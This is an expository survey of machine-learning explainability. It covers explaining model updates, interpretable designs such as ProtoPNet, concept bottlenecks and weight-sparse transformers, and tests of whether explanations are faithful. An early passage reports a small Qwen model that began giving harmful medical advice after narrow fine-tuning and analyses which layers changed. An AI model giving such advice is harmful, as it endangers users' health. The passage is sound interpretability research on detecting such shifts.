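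An update to a language model can change billions of weights slightly, so a list of the differences explains little. Explaining only the new version doesn't help much either. A new credit model may rely heavily on late payments, for example, but the old one may have done so too. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore propose explaining the difference itself. Developers would choose a measurable behaviour, such as the refusal rate, and decide how large a change matters. They would then apply the same explanation method to both versions, on the same inputs, and compare the results. The paper lists ten requirements for such comparisons, including controlling for changes that any further training would cause and being able to test the explanation with interventions.

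They demonstrated the idea on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which gave harmful medical advice after training on a narrow set of texts. For one prompt, Integrated Gradients gave more weight to "mild" and "headache" in the new version than in the original. The two versions' activations differed mainly in the last three of the 24 layers. When the researchers replaced the new version's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original's, its answers became more like the original's.

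That last result is weaker than it may seem. Only two layers come after the replaced activations, so the answers would probably have become more similar even if the harmful advice had originated much earlier in the network. The researchers also used only 15 prompts, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, not whether they were safe. The experiment shows how to make such a comparison, but does not establish where the harmful behaviour came from.

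Other researchers compare internal features. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse describe training a cross-layer transcoder on a small multilingual model, then training it further on the activations of a version tuned for one language. In the version tuned for Arabic, the largest changes were in the last layer, where the most altered features tended to make Arabic words more likely. The comparison is valid only if each entry in the transcoder's dictionary still represents the same thing after the extra training, which researchers need to check.

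Developers who know what data they added in an update can also test its effect directly. They can leave out a suspicious group of examples, repeat the update from the old version and see whether the new behaviour disappears. This takes far less computation than training the whole model again, so they can repeat the test several times to separate the effect of the data from chance.

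## Can deep networks and language models be built to be interpretable?

Most of the methods described so far explain models that nobody can read. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should instead build models they can read for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the first one's behaviour. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so an explanation that is still needed alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten. Even an explanation that closely matches the model's predictions may give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the proprietary tool that American courts use to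 predict re-arrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought much larger gains. For defendants in Florida, the CORELS algorithm found three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the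 forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, black boxes could be banned when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can't easily charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

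### Replies

The argument about faithfulness succeeds against surrogates, which imitate a model, but a statement can be true of a model without imitating it. A counterfactual such as "The model would have approved you with no late payments" can be exactly right, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin's other objections to counterfactuals, such as that the smallest change differs from person to person, concern their usefulness rather than their truth.

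Her claim about accuracy has held up better on some data than on others. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* agrees with her about the tabular data that lenders use. But on the TabArena leaderboard of October 2026, the best tabular foundation models are clearly ahead of additive models on average. Her rule wouldn't forbid a black box where that gap is real, because it applies only when performance is equal. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that many real problems can't be modelled adequately in a readable form, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The pneumonia study shows a risk in that argument, since the most accurate models there might have sent asthma patients home.

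Nobody knows how to follow Rudin's advice for large language models. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), including Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they accept that language models have no known interpretable design, which often leaves post hoc methods as the only tools.

### Image networks that compare parts

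Researchers have had more success with image classifiers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of vectors $z$, one for each region. The model also stores a set of vectors $p_j$, called prototypes, and scores each prototype by its closest match anywhere in the grid:

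$$s_j = \max_z\; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

With a tiny $\varepsilon$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, and a squared distance of 4 gives 0.2. For each class, the last layer multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds the results, much as logistic regression does with its input features.

Besides rewarding correct labels, training uses two other terms, described in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023). One ensures that every picture has some part close to a prototype, and the other keeps pictures away from the prototypes of other classes. The software also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture, so that people can look at it. On a set of 200 bird species, the explanation might be that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look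 like those of one in the training data.

Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes, and that several ProtoPNets combined matched some of the best deep models of the time. The final sum is easy to follow, but the distances still come from an ordinary deep network. A person who sees two matching heads can't tell whether the network matched their colour, their shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a post hoc method to explain the prototypes, even though the model was built to be interpretable.

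### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has to name what it sees before it chooses a label. One part of the network estimates the probability of each named concept, such as "has wing bars", and a second part predicts the label from those probabilities alone:

$$\hat c_k = g_k(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c_1,\dots,\hat c_m)$$

TCAV looks for a concept in an already trained network, whereas a concept bottleneck model learns from data that include the right answer for every concept. If the model misses a bone spur on an X-ray, a doctor can correct that value and the model will update its diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this with models that predicted the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. Supplying the true values of two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Models with a linear final step gained less from corrections than nonlinear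 ones, although both kinds had been about equally accurate beforehand, so accuracy alone doesn't show how well a model will respond to correction.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck and gives it to a text classifier. The researchers took the 20 classes the model most often got wrong in each of three datasets and added one concept from the right class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for instance from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. The classifier clearly uses the captions, but the researchers had to know the right class to choose the concept, so someone who doesn't know it would probably gain less.

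Rudin's question also applies, on a smaller scale, to the final step of a concept bottleneck model. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, observe that this step is either a black box or simple enough to read but less accurate. They train small decision trees to imitate it and use the trees to choose which few concepts a person should check.

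A concept's value can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have wing bars, and no other concept in the model distinguishes them. With the true concept values, the model can only guess between the two. But if the concept detector and the final step are trained together, the detector may learn to give 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, which lets the final step separate them perfectly. Both values count as a correct "yes", so the concept's measured accuracy is 100%, and the explanation includes only wing bars. In a credit model, the hidden difference could be the postcode. Leakage also interferes with corrections, because replacing 0.90 with 1 erases the difference the final step was using.

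Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes this channel but usually lowers accuracy. Training can still produce wrong yes-or-no values that help the final step. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites four papers with "leakage" in their titles, including one about models that already use yes-or-no concepts.

Labelling concepts by hand is slow, so developers increasingly use language models to do it. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that earlier work ignored the uncertainty of these labels. Their method estimates each label's uncertainty and accounts for it in training.

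### Language models with named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) ties individual neurons of a language model to named concepts. Its classifiers can learn from more than 500,000 texts without paying for another language model to label the concepts. The design also extends to models that generate text, but the bottleneck restricts them much more. Concepts such as "polite" and "about debt" may be enough to classify a letter but not to determine its next word, so a model that generates text needs many more concepts or a way for information to bypass the named ones.

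The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the startup Guide Labs. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that it can trace every token the model generates to parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand and to training data. Guide Labs trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens and says it performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), also from the company, reports thousands of additional concepts that the model learned without being trained to, including British spelling and broken characters. A later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), claims that capability and interpretability improve together as such models grow.

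These are the developer's own results, and no independent test of them seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Can You See What's Inside?* describes how Morishige ran the model on his own hardware, so outsiders can try it. A critic on an online forum, in a post also called *Steerling-8B*, suspects that training the concept layer to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. Outsiders could test this by suppressing concepts and checking whether the text changes as their names suggest. But by the critic's account, the concept layer comes just before the output, so even if the concepts determine the next word, an ordinary, unreadable network would still select them.

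### Language models with few connections

To make a model's computation easier to follow, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

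To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss on code. Removing only the circuit from the intact model badly damaged its performance.

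The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates which kind it is. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and the researchers used it to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the same nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the circuit predicts that the model will wrongly write only one. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a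 new error is stronger evidence for an explanation than describing behaviour the researchers had already seen.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed total size, more zeros mean smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. Gao and colleagues closely studied three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

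The researchers don't expect the method to produce or fully explain frontier models. They hope to train a sparse model as capable as GPT-3 (2020), or one that imitates a large model on a narrow matter such as deception. In early tests, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model switched quotation marks too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

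### Back to named features

Another approach uses a language model, which remains uninterpretable, only to turn each text into a row of named features. A simpler model then makes the decision from those features. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) were among the first to test this, in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*. In one version, people chose features such as rigour, novelty and grammar, and Llama 2 rated research abstracts on them. In the other, GPT-4o was given 40 example rows and proposed the features itself, and a smaller model filled in their values.

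The results varied with the task. On 2,000 articles that Czech experts had graded from 1 to 5, features chosen by people gave an accuracy of 35.5%, compared with 34.3% for word frequencies and 40.8% for vectors from SciBERT, a language model that is not interpretable. Automatically chosen features were more accurate than word frequencies on reports of food hazards (93% against 91%), but less accurate at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 kinds (59% against 77%). These figures come from boosted trees and random forests, which are not readable even when their features are. The researchers used SHAP to explain these models, and separately extracted short rules from the features.

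*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) uses a logistic regression that people can read. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, writes ten yes-or-no questions as features and answers them for every example. The software then shows Claude which examples the regression got wrong and which features contributed little, and Claude proposes replacements. The software keeps a new set of features only if it scores better in cross-validation.

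| Test accuracy | News topics | Emotions | Credit risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 80.0% | 31.3% | 62.3% |
| Features written once | 82.7% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| Features after revision | 81.3% | 41.0% | 69.0% |
| Claude decides directly | 89.7% | 38.7% | 50.7% |

Each test had about 100 cases, a fifth of the 500 examples per task. The two-point lead over Claude on emotions is therefore about two cases per test, while the 18-point lead on credit risk is probably real. When Claude decided directly, it called 81% of applicants risky, although only half of them were. But the researchers had turned the credit data from a table into text, and they didn't compare the results with a logistic regression on the original columns, so it's unclear whether the lender would gain anything from using a language model.

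### Has the opacity only moved?

An exact sum of ten features explains little if nobody knows how the language model assigned their values. In the food-hazard task of Balek and colleagues, the most important feature was the type of hazard, which was the language model's own prediction of the answer. The rest of the model mostly had to pass that answer on, so being able to read it doesn't help explain how the language model arrived at the answer.

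A feature's name can also be wrong. Llama's grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.14 with a grammar checker's results. They had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts' grades, while the checker's results had almost none. Llama's ratings may have reflected how professional an abstract sounded. An author who corrected her grammar because of such an explanation might get the same rating again. When 41 people judged the names of the automatically proposed features, they found only four of 100 clearly irrelevant, but they did not judge the features' values.

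Butler and colleagues warn that a language model that fills in features badly can corrupt an otherwise readable model, and they say developers should test this step separately. Developers can do this if people can establish the correct value of each feature without the language model. In their credit model, the feature with the largest weight was whether an applicant uses more than 40% of her available credit. Anyone with her credit report can check this, and she can dispute a mistake. Nobody can check a feature such as "high rigour" in the same way. But ordinary software can also calculate the share of credit in use, so on this kind of data the language model is least useful for the features that are easiest to verify.

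## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

Attributions have no record to check them against, whereas a lender can check a borrower's share of credit in use against her credit report. Wang and colleagues point out that a method has to find one score per pixel from a single output, so infinitely many sets of scores fit that output. Nor can anyone check the scores against the network's weights, as they could with a logistic regression.

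Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful to the model by checking what should happen if it is. For example, removing the pixels that a heatmap scores highest should change the model's output, and a network with different weights should get a different heatmap. An explanation can pass one of these tests and still be wrong.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, software replaces the highest-scored pixels with a neutral colour, a few per cent at a time, and runs the network again. If accuracy falls steeply, researchers conclude that the highest-scored pixels were the ones the network relied on. The comparison of MExGen with SHAP applied the same idea to text.

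But accuracy may also fall because the altered pictures look unlike those the network was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. When new networks were trained on photographs with the same share of pixels replaced, accuracy was 63.5%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

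Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, the researchers removed the highest-scored pixels from every training and test picture, varying the share removed from 10% to 90%. They trained five networks from scratch on the altered pictures and averaged their accuracy. If the method is good, removing the pixels it scores highest should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

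Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on three datasets and at every level of removal. They did no better than a filter that marks edges without using the network. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of a picture, didn't beat random removal either. Two of its variants beat random removal by a wide margin: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

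Squaring the scores in a single map changes their ranking only by moving strongly negative scores up beside strongly positive ones. This change put the basic methods slightly ahead of random, so part of their poor result came from ranking evidence against a class as least important. Squaring alone doesn't explain the much larger gains of the two variants. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these variants tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. A new network can often guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover a whole missing object that way.

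This favors any method with blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the model or the data, so the changes couldn't add information about the model. The altered maps often got better ROAR scores, and blurrier maps consistently did better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar effect on small images, where smoothing one method's maps made it score as well as Grad-CAM, one of the two best methods in the test.

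Retraining has other drawbacks. If two parts of a picture contain the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, it could recognize a bird from the shape of the removed area.

### Models with a planted rule

Researchers can also build a case where they already know the correct explanation. They did this to test LIME on small regressions, TCAV on captioned photographs, and chains of thought on prompts with planted hints.

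In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name what had been added. Both were 99% accurate, so each must have used the object it had to name. Saliency maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The results were similar for pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label.

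This result is encouraging for two methods that failed ROAR, but the test is fairly easy. The researchers knew which object mattered but didn't know which of its pixels did, and they judged the maps by looking at examples. A map that highlights the right object could still rank its pixels badly.

Planting a rule in the data also doesn't guarantee that the model uses only the planted inputs. To check ROAR, Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with 16 inputs, of which only the first four carried information about the answer $z$:

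$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

Here $a$ is zero except in its first four entries, $\eta$ is noise that all 16 inputs share in the proportions $d$, and $\varepsilon$ is separate noise for each input. A deliberately bad ranking put the four informative inputs last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the other 12 were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until only the informative inputs were left.

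They took this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to plenty of such data has weights proportional to

$$a - d\,\frac{d\cdot a}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + 0.01}$$

which are generally not zero for the other 12 inputs. The model uses them to subtract the shared noise, just as the network in the brightness example subtracted a background pixel. Removing them really does damage that model, while a retrained model can manage without them. ROAR therefore measures where the data contain information that a new model would miss, which can differ from what the original model used. It suits someone studying the data better than someone checking why a particular model refused a loan.

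### When methods disagree

When the correct explanation isn't known, people often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost all thought the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared between methods.

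The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

$T_k(a)$ is the set of top $k$ features in explanation $a$. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same rank in both explanations. For the applicant in the credit regression, the gradient ranks the debt ratio first (−3) and late payments second (−0.8). Gradient times input ranks late payments first (−1.6) and the debt ratio second (−1.5). With $k=2$, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Yet both explanations are exactly right, because the gradient gives the effect of one more unit and gradient times input gives the contribution relative to zero.

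Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a small network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features was higher, but the data have only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. On a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

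On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they scored the same patches, while that between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored single pixels. The methods generally disagreed more on data with more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that their explanations are faithful to the model. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on pictures with missing patches, so they can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training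 a model so that explanation methods agree about it, which makes the explanations more consistent but doesn't show that they are right.

In a further study, about 25 researchers and practitioners chose between conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

### Randomizing the network

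Another check is to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too. Replacing the weights of the credit regression with random numbers changes the gradient completely, because the gradient is the list of weights. Weight times value is less sensitive, because late payments score 0 for an applicant who has none, whatever the weight.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this check to image networks. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the first. After each step, they compared the new heatmap with the original.

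The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the combination that had shown the stripes of the tiger cat, barely changed even when nothing the network had learned was left. The maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change, so those methods passed. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were mixed. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but the outline of the bird stayed visible because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline.

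In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Someone who judged the map by eye might have thought the network had learned to recognise digits.

The table compares these results with those from removal and retraining.

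| Method | Heatmap after randomizing the weights | Removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Worse than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline remains | Worse than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes | Worse than random |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Among the best, on small pictures |

A method can pass the randomization test, as the plain gradient does, just by depending on the model's weights in some way, so a wrong explanation can pass.

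Yona and Greenfeld objected that the result also depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network mostly responds to it, and a correct map for the trained network would highlight it too. The two networks' maps may therefore be similar and both be correct. To avoid this, they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's, as did the maps for the pictures with added shapes. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed on these tasks.

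The objection shows that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the network altogether, and that failing on one task isn't enough to rule out a method. But it doesn't make the method safe to use on ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues found almost the same map for a trained network and a random one. A user can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they doubt this requirement is strong enough to separate good methods from bad.

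### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The same idea applies to internal features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. As a control, they also used trained models in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

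To score each dictionary entry, a language model labelled it from the passages on which it was most active. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the label. In the larger models, scores were often similar for trained and random weights, and close to chance for the control. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the 70-million-parameter model.

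A random network can score well because it gives the word "debt" similar activations each time the word appears. An autoencoder can then find an entry that is active only on "debt", which makes the label "the word debt" accurate. The score measures whether a label predicts when an entry is active, not whether the model learned anything.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

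$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the entry's total activity. An entry that is active only on "debt" has entropy 0, and one equally active on "debt", "loan", "owed" and "arrears" has entropy 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones, as one would expect if later layers of trained models represent more abstract concepts. But entropy was also high in the control, where the activity was spread over unrelated tokens, so it indicates abstractness only when a sensible label also fits.

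### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions in the dictionary were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, they started random and could move at most about 37 degrees from where they started. In a third, the weights that determine which inputs activate each entry were random and fixed.

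They compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on several common measures. The average interpretability score, again based on labels written by a language model, was 0.87 for the best restricted version and 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. The table gives the other results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Probing measures how accurately a concept, such as the topic of a news article, can be detected from a single entry. Editing measures whether changing some entries can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language.

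| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation weights random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot be used to prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful internal features. For probing, one likely reason is that the dictionary has 73,728 entries, so some entry will probably match a concept by chance.

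The editing result is weaker than it looks from the near tie of 0.73 and 0.72. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should get 0.5. The version with fixed random directions scored 0.55, barely better than doing nothing.

The version that performs nearly as well as full training is far from random. Training could turn every entry up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, enough to give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real concept's direction, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in this model. When the researchers tightened the limit to about 18 degrees, which allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That result is better evidence for their conclusion, although training could still freely change the weights that activate the entries.

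Across two models and several designs, full training did significantly better than the restricted versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, but the differences were usually small.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic activations whose true directions they knew. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each autoencoder was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, four designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

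An autoencoder can thus reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its parts are wrong. TopK recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally common, but this advantage may not extend to language models, because restricted versions of TopK also came close to the fully trained version on Gemma's activations.

The two studies show that a high average score is no reason to believe in any particular entry in a trained autoencoder. The entries may still be meaningful, because a trained and a random dictionary can have the same average score even if only the trained one contains an entry for, say, missed payments. Researchers need to test an entry by changing it and checking a specific prediction, as they did with Claude's internal feature for 6 plus 9. They can then make a change of the same size in a random direction, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing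 the model in general.

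## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can pass every test in the previous section and still be useless to the person who reads it. A loan officer may want to predict a credit model's output for the next applicant, notice when the model is wrong about the current one, or make better decisions with it than she would alone. The model's developer may want to find faults before anyone uses it. Only experiments with people can show whether an explanation helps with these tasks, and success at one task is little evidence of success at another.

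### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression, a model simple enough to explain completely. Some people saw the model's weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for typical apartments, so any difference in how people responded to those apartments came from the presentation.

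The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The others guessed the model's prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although they would have done better on average by copying the model.

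The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, which made it much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message about the unusual number of bathrooms. Among people who got the message, seeing the weights made no significant difference. Without the message, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who didn't, as before.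 A lender could apply this by flagging unusual applications and asking the officer for her own judgement before she sees the model's.

The weights did help the researchers, who used them to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. The same display can therefore help someone with time to study a model and hinder someone judging one case after another. The participants were lay people recruited online, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

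People may also need to predict the outputs of a second model that resembles one they already know. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) explains the second model by how its weights differ from the first's. In the earlier example of an updated credit model, a borrower would only have to learn that each late payment now counts one and a half times as much. In experiments on health risks and air pollution, people understood the second model better this way than when they got a separate explanation of each model, though it took more mental effort.

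### Finding faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (*Interpreting Interpretability*, 2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for faults in a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used an additive model with its curves, and five used SHAP on boosted trees. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predicted chance of a high income jumped at that age.

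Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong with the jump at 38, and only one noticed that the same kind of employer appeared under three names. Ten doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but they could have doubted that without seeing a chart. On average, the participants found about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

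Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it as people who saw the real charts, and no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP's, which is some evidence for Rudin's preference for readable models.

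The two studies show that data scientists can misread a correct chart or use it to dismiss a justified suspicion. Neither study had a group that worked without explanations, so they don't show that the tools made anyone worse at finding faults. Kaur (2024) cites several studies in which practitioners and lay users trusted explanation tools too much.

For deep networks, the closest test is the earlier experiment with captioned photographs, where people who relied on saliency maps did no better than chance. They had to compare the importance of two things in the same picture. A fault is probably easier to see when a heatmap highlights something plainly irrelevant, such as the snow in the wolf photographs.

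### Making better decisions together

An explanation can improve a team's decisions simply by making the person more likely to accept the AI's advice. Suppose $p$ is how often a loan officer accepts the advice when she and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no decision. If $p$ doesn't depend on who is right, the share of correct decisions is

$$\text{both right} + p\,(\text{only AI right}) + (1-p)\,(\text{only officer right})$$

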